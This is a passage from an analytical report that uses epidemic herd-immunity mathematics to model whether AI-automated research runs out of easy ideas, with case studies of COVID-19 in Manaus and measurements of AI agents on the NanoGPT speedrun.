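The two fits also give different estimates of how much lockdowns achieved. If everybody is alike, depletion is too weak to explain why cases fell so early, so the restrictions must have done more. It is hard to tell from one wave of case counts whether a population varied a lot and had mild restrictions or was uniform and had strict ones.

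Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020), in *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*, built variation into their model instead of inferring it from the epidemic. They divided the population into six age groups, with contact rates from a survey, and three levels of social activity. Half the people in each age group had normal activity, a quarter had half as many contacts and a quarter had twice as many. For an R0 of 2.5, the herd immunity threshold was 43%, compared with 60% in a uniform population. Activity alone lowered it to 46% and age alone to 56%. At the threshold, the epidemic had infected 78% of the most active teenagers but only 15% of the least active people over 60. Britton and colleagues chose the activity levels arbitrarily and called the 43% an illustration, not a best estimate.

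The two groups agreed on the mathematics but had different values of v. The activity levels that Britton and colleagues chose have a v of about 0.23. With that value, the formula for varying contacts gives a threshold of 46.4%, almost the same as their 46.3% for activity alone (own arithmetic). Aguas and colleagues estimated a coefficient of variation of 1.6 for England in the version of their model where contacts vary, which makes v about 2.6, roughly eleven times as large.

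In *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic*, Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues (2020) offered an explanation for why early estimates of variation might be too high. From hospital and death data for New York City and Chicago, they estimated that Re fell as s to the power 4 or 5 during the first wave, but they put the long-term exponent at only about 2. People who met many others in March may meet few in the autumn, while other people become more sociable. A fast first wave can therefore infect enough of the people who are most active at the time to make cases fall without lasting herd immunity. With R0 = 3, exponents of 4 to 5 put the apparent herd immunity threshold at 20–24%, compared with 42% for an exponent of 2 (own arithmetic).

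Later waves contradicted the forecast that infecting 10–20% of people would end the pandemic. England and Scotland had another major wave in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Agência FAPESP, a Brazilian news agency, reported that Manaus also had one after Gomes and others had concluded that the city must have reached the herd immunity threshold.

The later waves are weaker evidence against variation itself. Gomes, Ferreira and colleagues eventually published *Individual variation in susceptibility or exposure to SARS-CoV-2* (2022), where they explain that their thresholds refer to the virus of early 2020 and would be higher for more transmissible variants. At v = 1, doubling R0 from 3 to 6 raises the threshold from 42% to 59% (own arithmetic). They also report that their estimates of variation barely changed when they fitted two waves instead of one, and agreed with surveys of people's contacts.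 This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but a threshold that holds only until the virus or people's habits change could not have supported the forecast of an early end.

The size of v is uncertain. In *A note on variable susceptibility*, Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér (2023) call the effect of variation almost impossible to measure. They show that including variation in susceptibility in a model is equivalent to assuming that a certain share of people were immune from the start.

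### From susceptible people to wasteful algorithms

The same mathematics can describe research in which the easy discoveries come first. The derivation below is original to this report, except for the borrowed epidemic formulas.

Suppose all the computing an algorithm uses for a task is removable waste. The waste comes from many separate flaws, each of which uses a fixed amount of computing. Let k be how easy a flaw is to find relative to the average, and let x be cumulative effort, scaled so that a flaw of average ease has probability e^(−x) of remaining.

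Flaws now play the part of susceptible people, and effort plays the part of infection pressure. If the waste follows a gamma distribution over k, the share w that remains after effort x is the same expression as before. Software efficiency A is its inverse, since halving the computing needed doubles the efficiency:

$$w = (1 + v\,x)^{-1/v} \qquad\text{so}\qquad A = (1 + v\,x)^{1/v}$$

Differentiating gives

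$$\frac{dA}{dx} = (1 + v\,x)^{\frac{1}{v} - 1} = A^{1-v}$$

This is Jones's growth equation with λ = 1 and a hardening exponent β equal to v. At v = 1, A is 1 + x, so each unit of effort adds the same absolute amount. As v approaches zero, A approaches e^x, and ideas don't get harder to find.

In this model, ideas get harder to find only because they differ in difficulty. The chip industry's β of 0.2 would mean that the ease of discovery has a standard deviation of about 45% of its mean. For the whole US economy, with a β of just over 3, the standard deviation would be about 1.8 times the mean (own arithmetic). If AI systems do all the research and λ is one, the returns to research r equal 1/v, where v is the square of the standard deviation divided by the mean. Progress then accelerates if the standard deviation is smaller than the mean.

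Variation therefore has different effects in the two fields. The amount of waste that a unit of effort removes falls as w to the power 1 + v, just as Re falls as s to the power 1 + v. But the percentage gain in efficiency depends on the share of the remaining waste that is removed. That share is the amount removed divided by w, so it falls as w to the power v. The effect of having fewer flaws cancels out, and only the greater difficulty of the remaining flaws reduces the percentage gain. This is why Re falls throughout an epidemic while r stays constant.

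The result depends on each flaw wasting a fixed amount of computing. Removing a flaw that wastes 1% of the original computing raises efficiency by about 1% at first, but by about 11% once total computing has fallen to a tenth of its original level. In the earlier example of an exhaustible field, each idea raised efficiency by the same percentage no matter when it was found.

### Pools that are not gamma-distributed

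The growth equation has a constant β here only because of the gamma distribution. *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* gives a more general rule. For any distribution of susceptibility with a finite variance, as infection pressure rises, the average susceptibility of the people who remain falls at a rate equal to the variance in susceptibility among them.

Let m be the average ease of discovery of the remaining waste and V its variance. Each unit of effort raises efficiency by the fraction m, so m is also research productivity. The rule then gives

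$$\beta = -\frac{d\ln m}{d\ln A} = \frac{V}{m^2}$$

so the hardening exponent at any moment is the squared coefficient of variation of what is still undiscovered (own derivation). A gamma distribution keeps the same coefficient of variation as the easy flaws disappear, which makes β constant. Two other distributions in the same paper behave differently. The table starts all three with β = 0.5 (own arithmetic from the paper's formulas).

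| Distribution of ease of discovery | β at the start | β after 2 doublings of efficiency | β after 10 doublings | Limit on efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Gaussian | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.11 | None |
| Gamma | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| Poisson | 0.5 | 1.6 | Out of reach | 7.4 times the start |

The Poisson pool has a limit because some flaws have an ease of discovery of exactly zero, like people who never catch a disease however much they are exposed. Research productivity in this pool falls in proportion to the headroom, which is Burtsev's finite-limit formula with q = 1. The same formula also describes a field of equally easy ideas that each raise efficiency by the same percentage.

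The gamma distribution may be a fair approximation in the long run. *Power-Law Population Heterogeneity Governs Epidemic Waves* (2020) shows that if the number of people with very low susceptibility follows a power law, the susceptible population approaches a gamma distribution as the epidemic proceeds. In research, the hardest flaws would then eventually determine β, and measurements made while people are still finding the easy ones could give a different value. Nobody has measured how the ease of finding improvements to AI algorithms varies, so the choice of distribution is a guess.

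All of these models assume that each flaw stays as easy or hard to find as it was at the start. Tkachenko and colleagues explained the risk of further COVID-19 waves by dropping the equivalent assumption that each person's susceptibility stays constant. Similarly, new research tools could make a hard flaw easy to find.

### A limit that past data do not show

So far the algorithm has consisted entirely of waste, so its efficiency could grow without end. A real algorithm needs some computing however good it becomes. We can add this irreducible cost as a fixed share f of the original computing:

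$$A = \frac{1}{f + (1-f)\,w} \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \beta = \frac{1+v}{1 - fA} - 1$$

The highest possible efficiency is 1/f, so fA is the fraction of it already reached. β is almost exactly v while that fraction is small, and grows without bound as the fraction approaches one.

The table compares two pools of ideas, both with v = 0.5. One has no irreducible cost. In the other, the irreducible cost is 0.1% of the original cost, which limits efficiency gains to 1,000-fold. The first doubling of efficiency takes two researcher-months in both (own arithmetic).

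| Doubling | Efficiency reached | Researcher-months, no limit | Researcher-months, limit of 1,000 | β measured from the last two doublings, limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | – |
| 2nd | 4 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.50 |
| 4th | 16 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 0.51 |
| 6th | 64 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 0.55 |
| 7th | 128 | 16.0 | 18.5 | 0.61 |
| 8th | 256 | 22.6 | 31.0 | 0.74 |
| 9th | 512 | 32.0 | 66.7 | 1.11 |
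| 10th | 1,024 | 45.3 | No finite amount | – |

Over the first five doublings, the efforts needed in the two pools differ by less than 4%, and real measurements of algorithms are much noisier than that. On a log-log chart of research productivity against efficiency, the points from both pools would lie close to the same straight line. Fitting a line to them would give a β close to 0.5 whether the limit was 1,000-fold or a million-fold, so the fit could not be used to tell which limit applied.

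If AI systems did this research and their number doubled each time efficiency doubled, each of the first eight doublings would take less time than the one before, but the ninth would take longer than the eighth. With λ = 1, the loop's strength falls to one when efficiency reaches a fraction (1 − v)/2 of its maximum. For v = 0.5 this is a quarter, so the whole slowdown takes place within the last two doublings before the limit.

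The models in the previous section gave much more warning because they assumed that returns fall steadily from the start. In Davidson and Houlden's middle case, r begins at 1.2 and falls to one after about seven of 40 doublings. If we keep their starting values and limit but use a gamma pool with an irreducible cost, r stays above one for about 35 doublings (our arithmetic, with an initial β of 0.25 and feedback of 0.3).

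Burtsev argues that the slope of a benchmark trajectory cannot show whether a system is self-amplifying, and that researchers should instead estimate feedback and hardening over successive development cycles. In the example above, those estimates would correctly show that the loop was above one for eight doublings, but give little sign of how close it was to the end. Researchers would need a separate estimate of the least computing the task could require to judge that.

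## Can the stock of easy ideas be refilled?

A population can regain susceptible people through births, fading immunity, and mutations that let a virus get past old immunity. If research has equivalents of these, a self-improvement loop whose reproduction number has dropped below one could rise above it again.

### How a disease settles at one

Births and fading immunity change the equation for susceptible people, but they leave the equation for infectious people almost untouched:

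$$\frac{1}{i}\,\frac{di}{dt} = c\,(R_0\,s - 1)$$

If the number of infectious people stays level for years, the right-hand side is zero, so s = 1/R0 and Re = 1. If the disease comes in regular waves, average both sides over a full cycle. The left side averages to zero because i ends where it began, so the average susceptible share is 1/R0 and the average Re is 1. This holds however new susceptible people are added, provided b and c stay constant.

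At this balance, the speed of the refill therefore determines how many people are ill but doesn't affect the susceptible share. The table shows this for the town of 10,000 with R0 = 2. The last column gives the time after the first epidemic until 5,000 people are susceptible again, when a new case could start a second epidemic (own arithmetic, assuming no infections in the meantime).

| Source of new susceptible people | Susceptible at balance | Infectious at balance | New infections per day | Time until a second epidemic is possible |
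|---|---|---|---|---|
| Births, with a lifespan of 70 years | 5,000 | 2 | 0.2 | 33 years |
| Immunity that lasts ten years on average | 5,000 | 14 | 1.4 | 4.7 years |
| Immunity that lasts one year on average | 5,000 | 133 | 13 | 5.6 months |

With only two infectious people on average, the disease would soon die out by chance in a town this size. It would return when a traveller brought it in, so the town would have occasional epidemics instead of a steady trickle of cases.

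### Manaus

A new variant can refill the stock of susceptible people much faster. The best-known example is Manaus, the Brazilian city whose first wave of COVID-19 Nguyen and colleagues used to test their bound on overshoot.

*Three-quarters attack rate of SARS-CoV-2 in the Brazilian Amazon* (Buss, Prete et al., 2020) tested monthly samples from blood donors in Manaus for antibodies. It estimated that 52.5% of people had antibodies in June 2020. The share of donors who tested positive then fell to 25.8% by October, because antibodies fade. The paper corrected for this by assuming that few people caught the virus in July and August, so the drop in those months came mainly from fading. The corrected estimate was that 76% of the city had caught the virus by October (95% confidence interval 67% to 98%). With an R0 of 2.5 to 3, the herd-immunity threshold would be 60–67%, so Manaus seemed to have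 passed it.

Hospital admissions had stayed fairly low from May to November, even as the city relaxed its restrictions. But Sabino, Buss and colleagues (2021), in *Resurgence of COVID-19 in Manaus, Brazil, despite high seroprevalence*, counted 3,431 admissions in the first 19 days of January 2021, compared with 552 in the same days of December. They gave four possible explanations, and more than one could be true:

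- The blood-donor study had overestimated the first wave. Sabino and colleagues replied that even 52.5% should have given the city enough immunity to avoid a larger outbreak.
- Immunity had begun to fade. Most people in Manaus who caught the virus had done so seven or eight months earlier, and a study of British health workers had found that reinfection was uncommon for up to six months. They thought fading alone was unlikely to explain the wave.
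- A new variant could infect people who were immune to the old one.
- A new variant spread more easily.

Faria, Mellan and colleagues (2021), in *Genomics and epidemiology of the P.1 SARS-CoV-2 lineage in Manaus, Brazil*, dated the origin of the variant, called P.1 and later Gamma, to about mid-November 2020. They found that its share of sequenced samples rose from zero to 87% in about seven weeks. They then fitted a model with two kinds of virus to deaths and genetic data. In the median estimates, P.1 was twice as transmissible as the older lineages (50% credible interval 1.7 to 2.4 times) and evaded 32% of the protection from earlier infection (21% to 46%). A more transmissible variant would have needed to evade less immunity to cause the same wave, so the data could not determine the two numbers separately.

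Changes of this size are enough to produce a second wave. Suppose the old virus had an R0 of 3 and 25% of people were still susceptible, which gives an Re of 0.75. Doubling the transmissibility raises Re to 1.5. If the virus instead evades 32% of immunity, 49% of people are susceptible and Re is also about 1.5. With both changes, Re is about 2.9 (own arithmetic, ignoring any cut in contacts).

The size of the first wave is still somewhat uncertain. Prete, Buss and colleagues (2022), in *SARS-CoV-2 antibody dynamics in blood donors and COVID-19 epidemiology*, improved the correction for fading antibodies by following repeat blood donors, and estimated that 75% of the city had caught the virus by December 2020. This is a useful check on the method, but it comes from largely the same team and again relies on blood donors. *Modelling of Waning of Immunity and Reinfection Induced Antibody Boosting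 of SARS-CoV-2* (2022) points out that if each wave had infected 76% of people, 52% would have caught the virus twice within a year.

The second wave may have infected fewer people than the hospital figures suggest, though. Alexander, Dye and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection over two epidemic waves in Manaus, Brazil*, linked successive blood donations from the same people and estimated about 4.1 times as many suspected COVID-19 admissions per infection at the second peak as at the first. The variant seems to me the best-supported explanation for the second wave, perhaps along with an overestimate of the first. Buss and colleagues thought restrictions and distancing had helped to end the first wave, as well as immunity.

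A research field can regain easy ideas in two ways. Someone can add new ideas to the pool, much as births add susceptible people to a population. A stronger searcher can also find ideas that were out of reach before. This resembles what happened in Manaus between November and January, when the virus changed much more than the people did and the new variant, P.1, infected people whom the old virus could not.

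### New paradigms

Burtsev lets the highest reachable capability, X, change. He suggests that new architectures, training methods or theoretical insights could raise it, either gradually or in a jump. R_AI is proportional to the headroom X − x, so a jump in X raises R_AI immediately.

In this example, the recursive gain is 6, closure is complete and the exponent q is 2, so R_AI is three times the headroom. With the limit at X = 1, R_AI falls to 1 when capability x reaches 0.67, and to 0.6 when x reaches 0.8. A breakthrough then moves the limit to 1.5, which raises the headroom from 0.2 to 0.7 and R_AI from 0.6 to 2.1. Progress immediately becomes about 5.4 times as fast, and the loop amplifies itself again until x = 1.17. If the breakthrough had moved the limit only to 1.1, progress would have almost doubled in speed, but R_AI would have reached only 0.9 (own arithmetic from his formulas).

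Burtsev concludes that AI could go through several episodes of self-amplification, as each paradigm opens new opportunities and researchers use them up. This resembles a disease that returns in waves.

Suppose instead that the refill is slow and steady, with X rising by 0.02 a year, about half the speed at which capability initially grows in Burtsev's baseline without feedback. Better AI keeps making research more productive, so researchers use up headroom faster than it grows. Eventually they find each improvement almost as soon as it becomes available, and capability also rises by 0.02 a year, however strong the feedback. Unlike Re, which settles at one, R_AI keeps falling towards zero, because more productive researchers leave less headroom unused (own derivation, with constant gain and closure).

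In an epidemic, infectious people recover, so their number falls when susceptible people become scarce. This gives the stock of susceptible people time to rebuild. AI researchers have no equivalent of recovery, so their number keeps growing while easy ideas are scarce.

Burtsev's model allows new paradigms to keep arriving during a software-only acceleration, in which software improves while the amount of computing stays fixed, because a jump in X requires no new hardware. Whether they would arrive depends largely on whether AI systems can invent paradigms as well as improve existing ones, and on how much computing it takes to test one. Davidson and Houlden leave paradigm shifts out of their simulations, along with the opposite case, in which the present paradigm is exhausted soon after AI takes over the research. They think that 30 years of progress in one year would require either efficiency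 gains of 30 orders of magnitude or a major paradigm shift, and consider the shift more likely.

### New combinations of old ideas

Researchers can also refill the pool by combining existing ideas. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Suppose one pair in a hundred yields a useful new idea. In a field with 50 ideas, a new one creates 50 new pairs and leads to half a further idea on average. In a field with 200 ideas, it leads to two. This number is similar to a reproduction number, but it rises as researchers make discoveries (own arithmetic).

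The economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of growth on this point in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). He argued that possible ideas multiply so fast that the limit on growth may be our capacity to turn them into usable ones.

Most combinations may be worth little, however. Charles Jones studied this case in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023). If very good combinations are extremely rare, as when values follow an exponential distribution, the value of the best of N combinations grows only with the logarithm of N. Ten ingredients make about a thousand combinations, and the best is worth about 7.5 times the average. Twenty ingredients make about a million, and the best is worth about 14.4 times the average (own arithmetic). Each extra ingredient doubles the number of combinations but adds about the same small amount to the value of the best. Jones showed that combinatorial growth in the number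 of recipes can then support steady exponential economic growth. On this account, recombination can keep a field from running out of good ideas without making its progress accelerate.

A software-only acceleration would keep supplying new combinations of ideas, because each discovery can be combined with earlier ones. But researchers would still have to test them with a fixed amount of computing power. A company that can run 1,000 experiments a year would need about five years to try every pair of a hundred ideas, and each success would add more pairs to test. AI systems that could judge a combination without running it would ease this problem, but it is unclear how much of the testing they could replace.

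### More computing

Some ideas become useful only when computers are large enough. Davidson and Houlden suggest that researchers may have been finding easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, because nobody had tried to design algorithms for that scale before. If so, the growth of computing has been refilling the stock of easy ideas, and past measurements of the returns to research, r, include that effect.

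They correct for this by comparing two estimates of how fast image-recognition algorithms have improved. Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency has doubled every nine months. OpenAI, which measures how much computing it takes to reach a fixed level of performance, estimates that efficiency has doubled every 16 months. Using the slower rate as a guide to progress without new hardware scales lowers r from about 3 to about 1.7 (3 × 9/16).

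This correction has a large effect on their forecast. They lower r again, to 1.2, because they expect returns to fall as software nears its limit. Without the hardware correction, the same final adjustment would give an r of about 2.1. Returns would then stay above one until AI had used up about half of the headroom, compared with a sixth when r is 1.2 (own arithmetic).

The correction is rough, because the two estimates may differ for other reasons too. Davidson and Houlden note that OpenAI's method doesn't hold hardware constant. As algorithms improve, reaching the same performance takes less hardware, so the test moves to smaller scales. They think progress at a fixed scale might be slightly faster.

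Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give more direct evidence that an algorithm's value can depend on scale. They trained language models of different sizes with transformers, the design behind today's large language models, and with LSTMs, an older design. The advantage of transformers grew with the amount of computing. The benefits of many other innovations they tested changed little with scale.

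If a new method needs C^0.8 units of computing to match what the old method does with C units, it is 2.5 times as efficient when C is 100, 6.3 times when C is 10,000 and 16 times when C is a million (own arithmetic). The gain from one discovery therefore keeps growing for years, as long as the available computing does too. An economist who counted only research effort would credit all of that gain to the researchers.

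This refill would stop, or at least slow sharply, during a software-only acceleration. Some of it might continue if more capable models, rather than more chips, open up new ideas, because better software raises capability on the same hardware. Davidson and Houlden assume that the refill stops. In practice they expect computing to keep growing during an acceleration, but building data centres takes much longer than improving software.

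### Stronger searchers

In the previous section, an idea's ease of discovery was a fixed property, and any searcher could eventually find it. Cunningham and Shetty make a different assumption. In their apple-picking model, AI agents are robots that can reach the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones at all. People can reach every apple, although more slowly. (In a later version of the model, robots can outgrow people.)

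Let F be the share of ideas within the agents' reach. Let E_H be the spending on people and E_A the spending on agents, and let h and h_A be the rates at which each finds ideas that remain. The share still unfound is then

$$u = F\,e^{-h E_H - h_A E_A} + (1-F)\,e^{-h E_H}$$

People and agents both help with the low ideas, but only people help with the high ones. So if agents work alone, u never falls below 1 − F.

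Suppose that agents can reach 30% of the ideas and, for the same money, find them ten times as fast as people do (h = 0.05 for people and h_A = 0.5 for agents). The table shows my own calculations, starting with a fresh field.

| Total spending | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 5% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% |
| 5 | 28% | 22% |
| 10 | 30% | 39% |
| 20 | 30% | 63% |

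The agents are ahead until spending reaches about 7, then the people are. Cunningham and Shetty use this crossing point to express an agent's ability as an amount of human work. They see roughly the same shape in results from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which people and agents have competed.

In this model, returns on spending diminish much faster for agents than for people. Agents find 28% of the ideas with the first five units of spending and about 2% with the next five, while people find 22% and then 17%. However much a company spends on agents, they will never find more ideas than people could find with about 7.1 units. Making the agents ten times cheaper doesn't change this limit, but extending their reach from 30% to 50% of the ideas almost doubles it, to 13.9 units (own arithmetic).

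This conflicts with Davidson and Houlden, who convert every gain in capability into an equivalent number of extra AI copies. In the apple-picking model, no number of copies can replace a longer reach. Cunningham and Shetty show that when their model is put into Jones's equation, human effort has constant returns but agents' effort has falling returns. Even an accurate estimate of r from decades of human research might therefore not apply to agents.

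In one passage they guessed that agents as of March 2026 could advance well-studied optimisation problems by about as much as a professional could in a week, and in another by about as much as in a month. They called the evidence for the month figure very loose. Contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun, where people and agents try to shorten the training of a small language model, are relevant to the estimate.

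### Progress in jumps

A company gets the most from its budget by spending on agents first and switching to people when another unit of spending would yield equal progress from either. In the example, that happens after 2.7 units, when the agents have found 22% of the ideas. People then start from a more advanced point, but each unit still finds about 5% of the remaining ideas, the same proportional rate as without the agents' earlier work (own arithmetic).

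When a new generation of models can reach higher, the process repeats. If reach grows from 30% to 50%, the new agents can find as much as 6.7 units' worth of human work beyond what the old ones could have found (own arithmetic). Each generation of agents is like a new variant of a virus, and a field that the old agents had exhausted becomes productive again. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who expected something similar for the Erdős problems, a large collection of open questions. He said that AI had helped solve about fifty, that some six hundred were left, and that the next big advance in models might bring a few more within reach.

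Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smoother than this, because companies release models often and keep improving the software around them, and because AI also helps people with their own work. Human discoveries can also create easy work for agents. For example, when somebody invents a new training method, agents can tune its settings. This last effect actually refills the stock of easy ideas, but the basic model leaves it out.

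### When the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and Shetty then apply the model to research on AI itself, where the ideas that agents find make the next generation reach higher. They assume that each generation finds every idea within its reach. Let B be the reach that the next generation gains for each idea found, and let f be the density of ideas, meaning the number per unit of reach, just above the agents' present limit. If reach grows by one unit, agents find f new ideas, and these raise the next generation's reach by B × f. Without human help, the loop sustains itself only if

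$$B \times f > 1$$

This condition assumes that nobody has yet found the ideas just above the agents' limit. If people have already found a share H of them, the left side becomes B × f × (1 − H) (own derivation from their equations). Past human research therefore weakens this loop, although it also helped to build the agents.

In this example, ideas are grouped by level of difficulty, and 100 ideas let the next generation reach one level higher. Each level up to 15 has 120 ideas, and each level above that has 60. The first generation in the table reaches level 11, one level higher than its predecessor (own arithmetic).

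| Generation | Highest level reached | New ideas found | New ideas per idea found by the previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 120 | – |
| 2 | 12.2 | 144 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 173 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 15.4 | 185 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 17.2 | 111 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 18.3 | 67 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 19.0 | 40 | 0.6 |

Each generation finds more than the last until the ideas thin out at level 15. After that, the gains shrink by 40% with each generation, and no generation finds the ideas above level 20.

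In the earlier research models, continued effort eventually finds every idea. Here the loop has a final size, as an epidemic does, because agents never find ideas above their reach, however long they search. It also overshoots, continuing for five levels after B × f falls below one. The last column of the table is close in meaning to Re. It gives the number of new ideas per earlier idea, and when that number is below one, the agents' contribution dies out.

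People can restart a stalled loop, much as travellers can reintroduce a disease. If people find 100 ideas above level 20, the next generation of agents gains a level and finds 60 ideas. Later generations bring the agents' total to 150 (own arithmetic, assuming that the agents would not find the same ideas as the people). For each generation to find more ideas than the last, though, the agents need a denser region of ideas, which a new paradigm might provide.

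Agents' reach can grow even if computing is fixed, because better software can produce a more capable model on the same machines. But this growth stops when agents stop finding ideas, whereas births keep adding susceptible people after an epidemic ends. Scarce computing for experiments may also slow progress, as Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge, though they treat progress as the product of thinking alone.

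They call the self-improvement part of the model a proof of concept, and nobody has measured B or f. They guess at how the density differs between kinds of AI research. They expect few low ideas in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, because testing a change at full scale is slow and expensive. They expect more in the prompts and supporting software that help people get the most out of a finished model, where an agent can try thousands of variations cheaply. A loop could therefore be above one in work on prompts and software and below one in pre-training. The success of current agents can't settle this, because the loop depends on how many ideas lie just above their reach, not on how many lay below it.

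## Do single optimisation problems show easy ideas running out?

A few single optimisation problems have public results and estimates of the effort behind them. The best documented is a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun fixes the hardware (eight Nvidia H100 chips), the training text and the quality the model must reach. Contestants may change almost everything else. The speedrun started from a 45-minute training run by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and Keller Jordan's *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024) is the public log of the runs that followed.

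METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which brought the time down to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds). By June the record was 79.7 seconds. Wang (2026) then reported a run of 77.34 seconds by an automated research system from the company Recursive.

The table combines these figures with dates from Jordan's log and from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. The last two columns are this report's own calculations.

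| Period | Training time, minutes | Speed-up | Months to halve the time at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to November 2024 | 45 to 5.0 | 8.9 times | 1.8 |
| November 2024 to January 2025 | 5.0 to 2.9 | 1.7 times | 2.9 |
| February to July 2025 | about 3 throughout | almost none | – |
| July to about October 2025 | 3.0 to 2.3 | 1.3 times | about 8 |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 2.3 to 1.43 | 1.6 times | about 7 |
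| March to June 2026 (latest time claimed) | 1.43 to 1.29 | 1.1 times | about 20 |

Progress clearly slowed after January 2025 and stayed flat for months. A reader commenting on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recalled the impression at the time that the contest had saturated after a 15-fold improvement. The record time then halved again in about eight months, so the pause was a poor indicator of how many ideas were left. Calendar time also doesn't measure how hard people were working.

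### Borrowed ideas came first

METR's April note sorts the 77 records by how obvious the idea was, with help from Claude Code. One shallow record came from upgrading PyTorch, the software library the code runs on. Record 12 gained 30%, mainly from a new PyTorch feature. Muon, a new optimiser (the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters), is at the other end of the scale. It set record 3 by cutting the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, and developers of much larger models such as Kimi K2 have since adopted it.

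Shallow and moderate ideas account for about 21-fold of the 31-fold speed-up, and deep ideas for the remaining factor of about 1.5 (own arithmetic). But the ideas didn't come in order from easy to hard. Muon, a deep idea, was the third record, and two of the other deep ideas were records 58 and 62.

The source of the ideas changed more clearly. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, used an idea invented in the speedrun. The others applied or adapted techniques already published elsewhere. A third of the later records used ideas invented in the speedrun.

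The effort figures show the same change. In July, METR (2026) estimated that the records took about 1,650 hours of human labour, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the hours behind each change. A 1% speed-up took a little over an hour up to record 19 and has taken about 16 hours since.

Much of this twelvefold jump probably comes from the switch to original work. METR estimates that a copied idea takes about two hours per 1% and an invented one about eight times as long. The total excludes the hours that researchers elsewhere spent developing the copied ideas. So the supply that ran out around January 2025 was mainly published techniques not yet used in this program.

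The estimate of the hardening exponent, β, depends on which records are used. Comparing the early records with the later ones, I calculate a β of roughly 1.4, which would make a self-improvement loop slow down if λ is one. METR calculates a β near zero from the later records alone, where the effort needed for a 1% gain barely changed while speed roughly doubled. That would make the same loop accelerate. I trust METR's figure more, because most of the effort it counts went into the contest itself, but METR doubts that it would hold over a wider range.

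Ideas can also be running out while the effort per gain stays steady. The two contributors said that the remaining ideas were thinning out but that their own tools and intuition had improved. One doubling of speed is too little to reveal a moderate rise in difficulty, since a β of 0.5 would raise the effort needed for a 1% gain by only 41% (own arithmetic). The AI judge's estimates averaged 13 hours per record with a spread of 8, and they agreed only weakly with what the contributors remembered. In one case the judge estimated 7 hours for a change that had taken its author about 40.

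### What one agent gets for more money

METR's July study then tested how far AI agents could get alone. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value up to that budget, after which the human is.

Six AI models each started from record 78, at 85.56 seconds, and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on their own running costs and on experiments with 32 H100 chips. Human labour, at $150 an hour, cost about $2,500 per 1% gain. Because training times vary from run to run, METR tested each apparent improvement at least 40 times. After these tests, the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had no gains left.

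The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, gaining about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. At METR's rate, spending the same $10,000 on people would have produced a gain of about 4% (own arithmetic).

The agents' returns fell as they spent more. For the newer models, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same gain, so going from $5,000 to $10,000 achieved about as much as going from $500 to $1,000, at ten times the cost. Human returns appear to have stayed level. Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model predicts this pattern.

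The dollar figures depend heavily on how much a 1% gain is assumed to cost humans. At $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and at $10,000 it would be $14,400. METR says that the ranking of models stays roughly the same, though GPT-5.5 moves slightly ahead at $1,000. The agents also used their chips wastefully, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks that a more efficient set-up would lower the cost without improving the best result much.

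The agents apparently stopped before the ideas ran out. By June, contestants, some of whom may have had AI help, had cut the time from the same starting record to 79.7 seconds, a gain of about 7% (own arithmetic). GPT-5.5 had meanwhile produced about 650 variants, most of them permutations of the same few settings. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to merge, but called most of them "fiddling with knobs". His favourite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads the training data, which it developed by studying its own timing logs.

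A second experiment shows the same decline over longer runs. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, covers 153 runs by 18 models on another track of the speedrun. On this track, contestants change only the optimiser and related settings, and the score is the number of training steps needed. The agents had no internet access and started at 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The columns on steps saved are this report's own calculations from the published scores.

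| Model | Best result, steps | Length of run | Steps saved on the first day | Steps saved per later day | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 280 | 37 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 245 | 66 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 110 | 81 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 130 | 23 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 56 | – | 8% |

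Some of the fall after the first day is an artefact of selection. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the one that looked best after 24 hours, which favours runs with a lucky first day. But luck is unlikely to explain a fall as large as Fable 5's, from 280 steps a day to 37.

### How worked-over the problem already is

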